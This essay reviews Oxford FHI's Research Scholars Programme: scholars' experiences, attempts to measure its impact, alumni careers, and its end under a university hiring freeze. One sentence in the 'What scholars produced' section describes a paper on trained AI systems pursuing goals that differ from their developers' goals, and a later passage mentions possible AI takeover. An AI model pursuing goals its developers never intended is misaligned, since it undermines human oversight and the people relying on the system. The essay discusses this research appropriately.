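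But one scholar wrote that RSP had helped them much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with their career or their altruistic impact, and called this somewhat ironic. Those benefits were not the programme's stated aim, but Cotton-Barratt might have been less disappointed than most, because he thinks how people are matters so much.

### What the freedom cost

Several answers describe the lack of structure as a problem. The most detailed is from a scholar who had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision and had expected RSP to be similar. In mathematics, they had years of experience and a community of peers to help them assess their work. They could determine whether a proof was valid, and their supervisor had indicated which theorem to aim for. At RSP, they could use any method from any discipline, and often lacked the experience or guidance to know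 whether they had found a good paper, were making reasonable progress or should change their approach.

The project cycles would help with part of this, since a six-week project has a limited goal and a supervisor. But they were optional, so a scholar who found it hard to organise their own time still had to take the initiative to join one. The lack of a clear measure of progress was a harder problem. Quarterly reviews gave scholars other people's opinions of their work, but scholars picked their own reviewers, and someone who cannot yet recognise good work may not know whom to pick. FHI was still adding to the structure and did not publish when each part began, so some of the complaints may predate the remedies.

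Other scholars wrote that they had relatively little oversight, or that they had to experiment somewhat to find a management structure that worked for them. One pointed out that the lack of oversight also had obvious advantages. FHI could not have removed this drawback entirely without also removing much of what scholars liked.

One of the few philosophers among the scholars sometimes felt academically isolated and wanted more senior people to guide them in the subject. A scholar from another field felt the same, and expected this to be common among people who wanted to go deeply into a narrow topic. An advisor from outside the field can ask why a project matters, but may not notice that its central argument is already in the literature. FHI responded by introducing scholars to possible supervisors and paying for visits to experts elsewhere. It had also advised people with settled specialist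 interests to consider a PhD instead.

Some scholars missed working in a close team towards a common goal. The retreats and seminars brought people together, but most scholars worked on separate projects. One scholar noticed differences in age and research experience within the cohort, and took a while to get used to how much people judged actions by their consequences.

FHI funded travel, but this did not always lead scholars to engage with people outside the institute. One scholar had given fewer talks and attended fewer effective altruism conferences than in the previous two years at another organisation. They thought scholars had few incentives to do these things and needed a strong drive of their own. Another scholar had, in some quarters, travelled to the United States every few weeks for conferences and workshops. It was up to each scholar to take such opportunities, and those who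 did not risked the insularity that Cotton-Barratt had warned against.

Some scholars also complained of having too much to attend. One thought that talks, seminars and other sessions had hurt their productivity, especially in the first year. Another found it hard to protect time for projects when there were always reading groups, interesting conversations and colleagues' drafts to comment on. FHI's later structure had only about two regular meetings a week outside project cycles, so much of the pressure probably came from the lively environment that FHI considered its main attraction. More formal support would not have solved this unless it helped scholars say no.

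Sandberg describes a similar imbalance across FHI, where most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research and very few were about planning or organisation. He concluded that flexible structure is better than little structure, and that an organisation needs more structure as it grows, although it is difficult to add without slowing everything down. He was writing about the whole institute, and RSP, with its advisors, reviews and project cycles, was closer to the flexible structure he had in mind. But RSP's scholars also worked within the wider institute, and they could easily spend a week in stimulating discussion without anyone asking how their own project was going.

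## Judging whether the programme worked

In late August 2020, shortly before the first scholars left, a forum user named tamgent asked whether anyone was measuring RSP's impact. Cotton-Barratt replied that the managers were still finding their feet, but were combining five kinds of evidence:

- what scholars went on to do
- surveys and conversations in which scholars said how useful RSP had been, and what they guessed they would have done otherwise
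- a comparison with people who narrowly did not join
- how directly useful the scholars' work on the programme was
- the managers' own impressions of how much they had helped

Scholars' next jobs are the easiest outcome to record, but a good job may only be evidence that FHI had picked a strong applicant. The useful work scholars produced is more informative, but it doesn't show what they learned about choosing projects, which was the programme's main purpose. The managers knew the scholars well, but they were judging their own programme.

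Only the surveys and the comparison directly address what would have happened without RSP. In a survey, scholars have to guess what they would have done otherwise, and they may be generous to people who have been kind to them. The comparison avoids these problems because it is based on what similar people actually did. But those who narrowly missed out "for one reason or another" presumably included both rejected applicants and people who had turned down an offer. The rejected applicants may have been slightly weaker than the scholars, and those who declined may have had better options.

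The groups were also tiny, which is a particular problem if Cotton-Barratt was right that a few extreme cases account for much of the value. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 20 goes on to do 100 times as much good as each of the others, with or without RSP. If the managers compared ten scholars with ten people who just missed out, there would be a 48% chance that only one of the groups contained such a person. That group would do more than ten times as much good as the other, even though RSP had made no difference.

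Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish the results, because so few people had been through the programme and he wanted to protect their privacy. If two of ten leavers had said they would have done better elsewhere, their colleagues might well have worked out who they were. He liked the idea of publishing summaries once there was more data, but hadn't thought seriously about whether a summary could protect people's privacy and still be useful.

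No such summary seems to have appeared. Cotton-Barratt had also expected to check on former scholars after a few years, but by 2023 the programme had ended and he had left. Sandberg writes in his history of FHI that its junior researchers went on to "great things", but doesn't say what they would have done otherwise.

### Two imagined futures

Neel Nanda, another forum user, asked Cotton-Barratt to imagine that it was 2030 and RSP had succeeded far beyond his expectations. Cotton-Barratt pictured a stream of major new projects, led by scholars who had used their time on the programme to think seriously about what was possible. They would know many other people working to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, which would help them coordinate and recruit.

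MichaelA asked about the opposite case, in which RSP seemed to have had no impact. Cotton-Barratt imagined scholars doing fairly good things, but perhaps less good on average than if they had never joined. He suggested this might be because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation, or because RSP was fostering a community that was too inward-looking.

Outsiders would find the programme's failures much harder to spot than its successes. They can count new organisations, but a scholar who would have done more elsewhere may still have a respectable career. The new organisations are only partial evidence of success, since their founders might have started them anyway.

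Misha Yagudin asked whether most of the programme's value would come from scholars' direct work or from their influence on other people. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to say influence, but he thought this was true of most activities, including advising governments, because their value depends on what people do later. On that view, a complete list of scholars' work would leave out much of the programme's value.

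### The first scholars to leave

Ten scholars left in autumn 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced the plans of eight, and the other two did not yet want theirs made public. Only nine people had started in the first round, so at least one of the ten had probably joined in the second and left early, which FHI allowed.

| Scholar | Next step in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at a centre for the study of emerging technology, with a part-time master's in security studies |
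| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a funded Oxford doctorate in autonomous machines, with an affiliation to FHI |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of RSP |
| Ozzie Gooen | $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while completing an Oxford doctorate |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI |
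| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team |

Five of the eight were studying for a degree, about to start one or taking up an academic fellowship, so RSP had not shut them out of academia. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about exploring before a PhD, although Nelson and Prunkl were already well along the academic path.

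Four of the eight kept a post or an affiliation at FHI. This fits Sandberg's account, in which FHI wanted broader researchers for itself, but it is less encouraging if the danger was an inward-looking community. Only Gooen was leaving to run a new organisation, the kind of result Cotton-Barratt had said he would count as a great success. One founder out of eight is a decent start, though still a small number.

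### What scholars produced

The Future of Humanity Institute published a list of scholars' work that it was proud of. It called the list "incomplete-by-design" and said it had picked items partly to illustrate different types of success. The list leaves out any failures, and it also leaves out some achievements because much of the scholars' work was not public.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by van Merwijk and four other researchers, considers what happens when training produces an AI system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that goal differs from the one its developers trained it on. It is hard to say how much RSP contributed to the paper. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows two of van Merwijk's co-authors, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, discussing AI safety at FHI in January 2018, nine months before the first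 scholars arrived, so some version of the collaboration might have happened without RSP.

Scholars also worked on EpidemicForecasting.org, which combined epidemic models with human forecasts to help people make decisions about COVID-19. The project advised several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day. Scholars had the advantage of being free to drop other work and respond to an emergency, which a doctoral student in an unrelated field might have found difficult.

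But the university's administration limited what the project could become. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based partly on interviews with former staff, that the project's leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

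The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute is a third kind of result, a new organisation run by a former scholar. FHI also listed Foretold.io, a free forecasting platform where users could enter a full range of probabilities instead of a single number. The grant shows that an outside funder thought Gooen's plans worth backing in 2020, but not whether Gooen needed two years at FHI to form them.

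Other scholars ran summer schools and seminars, some of which attracted their own funding. Some advised the Czech and British governments on COVID-19 or the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. At least one gave detailed advice on founding a new institute, which FHI did not name. If RSP's value came mainly through other people, as Cotton-Barratt suspected, that advice may be as important as the papers.

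Ough adds that two scholars worked with the AI researcher Owain Evans on a test that major developers still use to check whether AI models answer truthfully. Evans was already an established researcher at FHI, so the idea may well have been his. The scholars may still have sped up or improved the work, but that benefit would not show up in a count of new projects led by scholars.

### Careers by 2026

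Several people from the programme were still working on closely related questions in 2026. Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page lists six of his articles from between January and April that year. He wrote five with Hadshar, the latest of which was about the good and bad effects of AI on how people come to know things. He wrote the other, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, with Lukas Finnveden, who had written about the future performance of language models while a scholar.

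Fin Moorhouse, another former research scholar, went on to work on the governance of outer space and on policy with the United Nations, according to his Longview profile. His Forethought page lists three articles with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2025, including *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and another article from January 2026.

These careers fit one part of the success Cotton-Barratt imagined, in which scholars would have a wide network and work together easily. They also fit his worry about an inward-looking community, since several of these people have ended up writing for the same organisation. Hadshar managed the programme rather than attending as a scholar, so collaboration with Hadshar shows the value of a good colleague more than that of the training.

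They are also only a few of at least 19 scholars, and they have public profiles. Someone who moved into government or a company, or who lost interest in the long-term future, would be harder to trace. Even with a complete list of careers, we would not know what the scholars would have done without RSP.

### The freeze and the end of the programme

RSP seems to have ended because FHI could not hire, not because anyone had judged it a failure. Sandberg writes that the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it covered new research scholars. Open Philanthropy had already agreed in spring 2020 to pay for future scholars, so the immediate obstacle was permission to hire them.

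FHI's staff and the university explained the freeze differently. Every former member of staff who spoke to Ough believed that it was meant to throttle FHI's work. Within the university, FHI had a reputation for being uncooperative over small rules. Staff travelled without risk assessments, for example, and once failed to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Sandberg concedes that FHI did too little to build a stable relationship with its faculty. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, got through the period intact. This suggests that the faculty could accept research on humanity's long-term future, even if FHI was harder to work with.

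It is not clear whether the third cohort ever started. Its interviews were due in early October 2020, and the freeze came around then or soon after. Ough reports that the university sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation, so a few scholars could have joined later. On its programme page, which lists work from 2021, FHI said it expected to take applications again that year, though the timing was uncertain, partly because of the pandemic. It did not mention the freeze. This shows that FHI hoped to continue the programme, but not that any new scholars arrived. Moorhouse was a scholar at some point, but neither profile gives the dates.

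Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI in August 2021. He must have stopped directing RSP by then, but there is no public record of whether he had handed it over earlier. He showed Ough his resignation letter, in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

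The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had written it hoping to help FHI improve, and that the world had lost "somewhere special".

The anonymous post *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI* says that RSP had ended by March 2023, and that the hiring freeze was partly responsible for both this and Cotton-Barratt's resignation. Its writer was campaigning for Bostrom's removal and gave no evidence that the freeze contributed to either. The freeze plausibly did help end the programme, because a programme that replaces its members every two years cannot last long without hiring. A link to the resignation would fit the letter's complaint about the university, but Ough does not report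 that the letter mentioned the freeze.

FHI's AI governance team escaped these restrictions by leaving the university in 2021 and becoming an independent organisation. Leaving would have been harder for RSP, because it depended heavily on the rest of the institute. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

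### A programme planned for 40 years

RSP's main horizon of about 40 years runs to 2060, counting from 2020, and its secondary horizon of about 15 years runs to 2035, so it is too early to judge the programme against either. But one can ask whether those horizons still look right.

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt's candidates for his own most valuable research included the argument that people should give extra attention to risks that might appear unexpectedly soon, since nobody later will be able to deal with them. He had seen some people change their behaviour because of this argument within a few months.

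In the same session, a user, jackmalde, asked whether extra resources should go to reducing extinction risk now or to investing for the future. Cotton-Barratt wanted substantial amounts of both. He counted specialised education as an investment for the future, and developing the careers of well-placed people as a way to reduce risk over the next fifty years or so. RSP could serve either purpose. But he accepted that for someone who cared only about risks in the next five years, the more patient strategies "don't look so great".

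His writing since then has been more urgent. In *The crucible* (May 2025), Cotton-Barratt described the world as "rushing forwards so so fast". Two months earlier, in the thread *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (2024), he had written that improving the future was a sort of race to get a good process steering events before a bad one took over. The bad process could be a takeover by AI or by humans. He gave no date for the race. He thought a good process would need much more powerful tools for working out what is true and for coordinating, and that the same tools would help people avoid extinction. Several of his 2026 articles sketch such tools.

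If AI transformed the world as early as 2027, to take a hypothetical date, that would be about seven years after 2020, less than half of Cotton-Barratt's shorter horizon.

That would weaken the case for a slow start to a career, but it would affect the two cohorts differently. A scholar who left in 2020 and went straight into research would have had about seven years to influence what happened, while one who joined in 2019, stayed for two years and then took a four-year doctorate would have had about two.
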